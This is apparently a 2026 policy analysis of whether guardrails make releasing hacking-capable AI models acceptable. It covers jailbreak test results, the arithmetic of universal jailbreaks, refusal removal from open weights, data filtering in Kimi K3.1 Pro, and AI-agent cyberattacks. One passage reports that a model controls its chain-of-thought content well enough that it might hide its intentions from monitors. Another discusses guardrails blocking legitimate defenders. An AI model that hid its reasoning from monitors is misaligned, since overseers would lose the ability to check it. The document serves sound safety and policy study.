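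The figures measure how much Astra's guardrails withhold from someone who asks directly. OpenAI separately tested how much a skilled jailbreaker could get.

OpenAI also judged the guardrails against three catastrophes: an attack program that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a breach of major financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. The company's Safety Advisory Group received an internal report on the guardrails and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders then decided the protection was sufficient.

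In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the Trump administration had reviewed Astra too. The process was voluntary, "But we of course did it," he said. By then the administration had developed the framework that the executive order called for, but the White House didn't plan to publish it. The public therefore knows that officials reviewed the model, but not what standard, if any, they applied to the guardrails.

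More is known about UK AISI's part because OpenAI summarised some of its results. In these tests, UK AISI examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought. When told to follow a rule about what to write in its reasoning, Astra did so 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control might be able to hide its intentions from a monitor, but UK AISI didn't test whether Astra would succeed.

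That mainly concerns the model's own misbehaviour rather than misuse by people, but UK AISI found a problem that affects both. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing, which could make it harder for outside testers to work out what the model was doing. UK AISI also had limited time and couldn't finish its tests of Astra as an agent.

Private organisations ran the outside tests of Astra's guardrails against misuse that OpenAI described in most detail. Four companies searched for jailbreaks, and SecureBio tested how the model handled biology requests with its guardrails on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

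OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The first organisations started with the full set of cybersecurity guardrails, and only a small group of testers could initially use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI warned that the guardrails would at first interfere with legitimate work more than it wanted.

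The jailbreaks that OpenAI's own testers found in Astra appear at least as serious as the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, but OpenAI found them before launch, added protections and then disclosed them. Anthropic had to deal with its jailbreak after launch, when another company had already taken it to the White House. When the jailbreaks were found and who reported them may have affected the two outcomes more than any difference in the strength of the guardrails.

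## Do guardrails make it safe to release a dangerous model?

US officials never set out in full why guardrails made it acceptable to release Fable 5 and the models that followed it. But their letters and the companies' statements point to an argument with five premises:

1. Companies can name the dangerous tasks in advance.
2. Guardrails block nearly all attempts at those tasks.
3. The remaining bypasses are narrow and costly, and companies soon detect them.
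4. Whatever still gets through adds little to what other tools offer.
5. Defenders gain more from the release than attackers do.

The conclusion is that a company may release a dangerous model if its guardrails are strong. Nobody stated all five premises together, and officials disputed one of them in June.

| Premise | Companies | US officials |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks are nameable | Implied by their published lists | Implied |
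| Guardrails block nearly all attempts | Stated, with test results | Known mainly from Anthropic's account of CAISI's view |
| Bypasses are narrow, costly and soon detected | Stated | Partly stated: the Commerce Department relied on promises to detect and report risks |
| What gets through adds little | Stated about Amazon's bypass | Disputed in June |
| Defenders gain more | Stated about finding flaws, implied about releasing a model | Stated about disclosing flaws, implied about releasing a model |

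A strong premise can partly make up for a weak one. Suppose people make N serious attempts at the listed tasks. Guardrails miss a share f of them, and the company fails to stop a share s of those in time. Each success does u more harm than the attacker could have done with other tools. Let U be the harm from dangerous tasks that nobody listed, and B the benefit to defenders and other users. Release is then acceptable when

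B > N × f × s × u + U

Halving f, s or u halves the expected harm from the listed tasks, so quick detection can compensate for a classifier that lets more dangerous requests through. None of the three reduces U, which depends on how good the list is.

### Naming the dangerous tasks

Attackers mostly reuse a limited set of techniques, so a list of them can cover many attacks. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 includes ransomware, phishing and attacks on the systems that direct internet traffic, and the company expects to revise it as it learns from real use. The cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although separate classifiers cover some of the topics they leave out.

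But many of the activities on the list are harmful only when the wrong people do them. Blocking the riskiest ones for everyone except vetted users makes the list workable, though it also blocks honest people who haven't been vetted.

A large task can also consist of parts that look harmless. Someone planning to steal customer records might ask separately how a program stores them, how to search a large database and how to copy files to another server. Programmers ask such questions every day, so a company can't put them on a list of dangerous tasks.

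Companies can reasonably reply that a user who splits up an attack has to plan it, which takes much of the skill the model was supposed to supply. Some steps, such as writing an exploit, are also hard to pass off as routine programming, and a review of the whole account may reveal how the pieces fit together. This reply is weaker if the attacker has another model to do the planning, because the company then sees only the innocent-looking parts.

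### Blocking nearly all attempts

Guardrails have performed well in tests. Participants in Anthropic's public bounty made about 50,000 attempts for each success, and Astra rarely wrote exploit demonstrations for ordinary users who asked directly.

Even guardrails that rarely fail let some dangerous requests through when enough people try. Suppose a model has 200 million users, and one in 10,000 of them makes ten dangerous requests a month, for a total of 200,000. If the guardrails miss 0.1% of those requests, 200 get through every month.

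However, one dangerous answer is rarely enough for an attack. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and each step needs its own way past the guardrails. If the guardrails fail 0.1% of the time, the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts per step, or 10,000 in all, and would leave nearly that many blocked requests in the company's records. With a universal jailbreak, which works for every step, the attacker might need 1,000 attempts to find it and then only ten more to complete the attack.

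A model with a given failure rate can therefore be well or badly protected, depending on whether getting past the guardrails on one request helps with the next. So even if companies block nearly everything, as they claim, the model is well protected only if the remaining bypasses are narrow.

### Detecting the remaining bypasses

UK AISI made slow progress towards complete attacks with Fable 5, which supports the claim that serious bypasses take a lot of effort. Anthropic can also search stored conversations for earlier uses of a bypass once it knows what to look for.

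It is less clear that companies will notice a bypass quickly. In June, the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of Amazon's bypass, and Anthropic then reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. This case fits poorly with the assumption that companies will detect bypasses, because the information came from outside. But a few researchers running tests leave far less evidence than a criminal group attacking hundreds of companies.

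Detection also fails if the data is missing or nobody acts on it in time. Some organisations are exempt from having their data stored, which protects their secrets but leaves the developer little to review. As for time, suppose an attacker with a working bypass can break into one company every six hours. The attacker can hit 12 companies if the developer takes three days to notice and close the bypass, but only two if it takes 12 hours.

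Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department in June addressed this weakness directly. They can improve the response to a known bypass but do little about one that an attacker keeps secret and uses sparingly.

### What other tools already offer

Anthropic's main defence in June was that other models could already do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. For a single request, this reasoning is sound, but applied to a series of releases, it is much less reassuring. Suppose each new model is 10% more useful to attackers than the best one already available. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, yet after ten releases the models are 2.6 times as useful:

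1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

A comparison with rival models also has to include their guardrails. GPT-5.5 may be able to do a task, but that doesn't help an attacker if it refuses. Open-weight models are a better baseline because attackers can use them without the developer's permission.

By that standard, closed models are still ahead, but not by much. UK AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter that reproduced the findings, the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, GLM-5.2's performance was closest to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier. The gap was somewhat longer on multi-step attacks.

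Companies could reply that a moving baseline is the honest one, since ignoring open models wouldn't make anyone safer. This is a good reply for a company deciding whether to block a particular request. A government that can influence several companies at once also needs to ask how much more dangerous the models have become as a group since some fixed date.

### Whether defenders gain more

The argument that defenders benefit starts with the old practice of responsibly reporting software flaws. Anthropic points out that the US government has long considered such reporting "clearly in the national interest" in most cases.

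AI has greatly increased the number of software repairs. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had received more than a thousand repairs in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At the time, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

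Finding more flaws helps only if people install the fixes. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explained in September that attacks are also easier to automate than defences, and Martin (2026) summarises the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI agent can tell whether it has succeeded because the exploit either works or doesn't. A defender's agent often has no such signal, and it works on systems that people are using. If it installs a faulty fix or blocks the wrong connection, it can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to check each important action, which slows defenders down.

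Chismon expects attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. This is a serious problem for the claim that release helps defenders more, though Chismon was discussing AI in general, not guarded models. Guardrails are supposed to shift the advantage to defenders by allowing repairs and blocking exploits, but they only affect people who use the guarded model. If attackers already have an unguarded model, withholding the guarded one mostly hurts defenders.

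Defenders used to accept refusals because commercial models were far better than open ones. Bianco argues that this no longer makes sense, because open models have closed much of the gap in reasoning while commercial models' guardrails have become stricter. He advises security teams to keep a model available that won't refuse their requests.

The claim that defenders gain more than attackers is harder to defend in biology than in software. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers within days, but a new vaccine takes months at best. The benefits of a strong biology model for medicine and research may be very large, but most of them don't protect anyone from a biological weapon made with the same model.

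### Open-weight models

All of this applies only when the developer controls the model. People who download an open model's weights (the numbers set during training) can run the model without an account and without the classifiers, fallback and monitoring that a hosted model would have.

When a model's weights are released, only its trained refusals come with them, and anyone who has the weights can remove those too. Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction showed that this requires changing little of the model. Attackers often don't need to remove refusals, since some open models refuse very little. According to Bianco, government-backed hackers switched to running models on their own computers after companies banned them from commercial services.

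A company that runs an open model for customers can add its own guardrails, but customers who dislike them can go to another host. The developer can't update or recall copies that people have already downloaded. According to The Decoder, UK AISI has warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Guardrails can be weak even before anyone removes them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and CAISI and UK AISI tested it before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the guardrails did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits or attack computer networks.

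Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest American models at this work. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws that OpenAI also used to test Astra, the most serious outcome is that the model runs code of its own choosing. The strongest models did this on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 did it on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

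The testers had switched off the American models' guardrails to measure their full ability. Ordinary users don't get that ability, so an attacker who can't jailbreak Fable 5 may get more from the weaker Kimi K3. Guardrails on closed models therefore hinder attackers most on the hardest tasks, which open models can't yet do.

Developers have reasons to publish weights despite these risks. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. A company such as Moonshot can still gain influence by letting others run its model, even if it lacks the hardware to serve every user. Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

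### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Guardrails can't be enforced once a model's weights are released, so a developer can try to make the model itself less dangerous. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data and the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general programming. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

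Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills, on a test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
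| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, the score would have risen by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and with them it still rose by 47.7. Leaving out the material therefore prevented only about a sixth of the increase:

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

The rest probably came mostly from better general skills. A model that can understand a large program, test an idea and learn from an error message has much of what it needs to exploit a flaw, even if nobody has taught it to hack. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The cuts evidently left it a very good programmer, as Moonshot wanted, but that skill also limited how much the cuts could achieve.

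This was not a full test of the method either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Kimi K3 could already exploit some flaws, so the data cuts mainly kept Moonshot from adding to this ability. A developer that filtered the data from the beginning might reduce the ability more, but would have to decide which parts of ordinary computer science to leave out.

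Someone with the weights could also train K3.1 Pro on the missing material. That would take suitable data, skilled people and a lot of computing power, since the model has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Most criminals couldn't manage this, but a government could, and a group that succeeded could share the retrained model with everyone else.

Comparing K3.1 Pro with DeepSeek has the same problem as using any rival model as a baseline. K3.1 Pro scored below an open model that was already available, so on this test its release added little to what attackers could already get. The version without the cuts would have set a new high for open models. If every developer stayed just below the best open model, the hacking ability of open models would stop rising. But a developer that exceeded that limit would raise it for all the others.

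### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. Security professionals had built such tools to test their own defences. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that both criminals and government-backed groups use it.

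The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such tools, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. However good Anthropic's and OpenAI's guardrails are, they can't stop an attacker who uses someone else's model.

The finding doesn't show whether guardrails worked on the models that have them. The NCSC sees the attacks that happen, not those that someone abandoned after a refusal. Attackers may have chosen open models because the commercial ones refused to help, or just because open models were cheaper. To find out, investigators would need to know which models the attackers tried first and what happened.

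Some resellers get accounts with an AI company and secretly sell their use to others. Buyers avoid the company's identity check, but its classifiers still check every request. Reselling also mixes many people's requests together, which makes each person's behaviour harder to follow, and if the company bans the account, the buyer can move to another reseller. The NCSC's finding is therefore stronger evidence of weak account controls than of weak classifiers.

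The attacks also matter for how companies measure uplift. A test of whether a model can do something no other tool can do would miss most of what the agents added, which was speed, thoroughness and low cost. None of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited was new, and the NCSC said their tools gave them no new abilities. But the agents could keep searching for a forgotten password or an unprotected connection, and find in minutes what might have gone unnoticed for years.

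Better guardrails on the strongest models would probably have prevented few of these attacks, because the attackers didn't need models that good. The NCSC said that ordinary security measures could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the agents were noisy enough to detect easily, although later tools might be quieter.

### Alternatives to guarded release

Instead of releasing a model with guardrails, a company can leave dangerous knowledge out of the model's training, keep it in-house, or offer it only to vetted users.

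| Approach | Protection against misuse | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded public release | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring | Blocks some honest users | Skilled attackers can find bypasses |
| Vetted users only | Checks on identity and purpose | Excludes many small organisations | Someone can steal or resell access |
| Holding the model back | No outside access | The public gets no benefit | Other developers catch up |
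| Removing the knowledge in training | The model is worse at the task | Honest users lose the ability too | General skills and later training can restore it |

Holding a model back gives the most protection while it lasts. If open models remain four to seven months behind, attackers will have a similar model after about half a year. The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose defenders with early access repair 20% of the remaining dangerous flaws each month. After two months, roughly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, 64% of the flaws would be left, and after five months, 33%. If no defenders have access, the delay achieves much less.

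A public release may also help rivals catch up. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Fable, according to The Decoder. If that is true, a model with strong guardrails helped improve one that attempted cyberattacks despite its own guardrails. Keeping a model private would prevent rivals from training on its answers, but guardrails against misuse might not, because many of the answers rivals want are harmless.

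Restricting a model to vetted users gives defenders most of the benefit of a release while giving far fewer potential attackers access. This works well in cybersecurity because a few large organisations maintain much of the software that everyone else uses. It is less helpful to a hospital or small business that has to find mistakes in its own systems, and it doesn't help the many people who want a strong model for work unrelated to security.

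Removing knowledge in training avoids this problem, since people can use the model for everything else without a classifier interrupting them. But restoring the missing ability for a defender who needs it is harder than relaxing a classifier. A developer could address this by training two versions, publishing the weaker one and giving the stronger one to vetted users. Moonshot has already trained both versions of K3.1 Pro, though it made the stronger one only for comparison.
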